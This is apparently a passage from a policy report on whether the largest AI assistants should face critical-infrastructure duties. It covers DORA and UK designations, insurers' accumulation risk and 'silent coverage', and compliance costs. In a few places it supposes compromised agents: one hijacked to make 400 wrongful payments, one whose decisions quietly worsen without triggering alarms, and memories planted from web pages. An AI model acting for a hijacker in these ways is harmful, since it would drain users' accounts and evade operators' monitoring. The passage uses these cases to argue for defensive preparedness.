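DORA and the British regime protect the financial system, so they treat an AI assistant only as something a financial firm uses. Both let authorities oversee suppliers that many firms depend on. The EU's first list under DORA, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain first designated four suppliers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*), and the total reached nine in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

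The British designations name particular legal entities. According to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, the designated Google entity is Google Cloud EMEA, which sells to businesses. This oversight may benefit a bank that runs Gemini through Google Cloud, but it doesn't benefit the bank's customers when they use the Gemini app on their phones.

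Rules of this kind also tend to measure how long a service is down. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes an AI system that stays available while its decisions get steadily worse, so no alarm goes off, and a competent hijacker would try to cause this kind of failure.

### One event and many insurance claims

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are independent. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that one event causes many losses at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 companies use one assistant and a single compromise causes every loss, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

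*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes most of the current exposure as "silent coverage," meaning that existing cyber and liability policies neither mention AI agents nor exclude them, so insurers may owe money for a risk they haven't priced. Some insurers are now writing exclusions. The report, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, recommends that insurers exclude accumulation risks they can't yet insure, such as failures of upstream model providers. This is prudent for insurers, but it leaves businesses uncovered when a popular assistant fails for everybody at once.

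Policy wording also determines what counts as one event. Suppose a hijacked agent makes 400 wrongful payments of $10,000 each, under a policy that pays up to $1 million per event after the customer covers the first $50,000 of each. If each payment is a separate event, all 400 fall below $50,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If the hijacking is one event, the insurer pays the full $1 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to consider specifying what makes losses count as one event, which would spare both sides a long dispute.

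To cover losses too large for insurers to bear, the report suggests a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster happens) and government backstops. In its worst case, a catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage and several trillion in lost output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after September 2001. A backstop could prevent that withdrawal, but it would also shift some of the cost of poor security to taxpayers, so governments should require security standards in return.

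### Whether to treat the largest assistants as critical infrastructure

The main argument for special duties is that a provider doesn't bear most of the loss when its assistant is turned against its users. The provider loses customers and reputation, but users lose money and private mail, so the provider has too little reason to spend on preventing rare disasters. A regulator can also see shared dependencies that individual firms can't.

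Reporting duties alone aren't enough. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event works poorly for autonomous AI, and a compromised agent could empty many accounts before the 24-hour deadline for the first warning. Duties to prepare would help more. A regulator could require the largest providers to practise restoring an earlier model, prove they can cancel every login token within an hour, and have two people approve each change to a system prompt.

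Such duties could entrench the companies they bind. If compliance costs $50 million a year regardless of a provider's size, that is about 4 cents per user for an assistant with 1.2 billion users and more than $4 per user for one with 12 million. Exempting providers below a certain number of users would spare small companies, but it would give those near the threshold a reason to stop growing. Official status could also attract customers who take it as a guarantee, and a company that expects a government rescue may take more risks.

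Forrester's *Total Recall* concludes from the June withdrawal that customers must now consider who can switch a model off and with how little warning. Designation could give government officials more power to switch models off, and an intruder or a badly drafted order could then interrupt a service that millions of people rely on.

On balance, there is a good case for duties that apply above a set number of users and cover the parts all users share: the update channel, the login system, the system prompt and the weights. The case for designating whole companies is much weaker, because it would put the same burden on a provider's experimental products as on the app a billion people use. Regulators could offset some of the entrenchment by also requiring the largest assistants to export memories and settings in a common format. The format would need to record where each memory came from, so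 that users could leave behind any that came from a stranger's web page.
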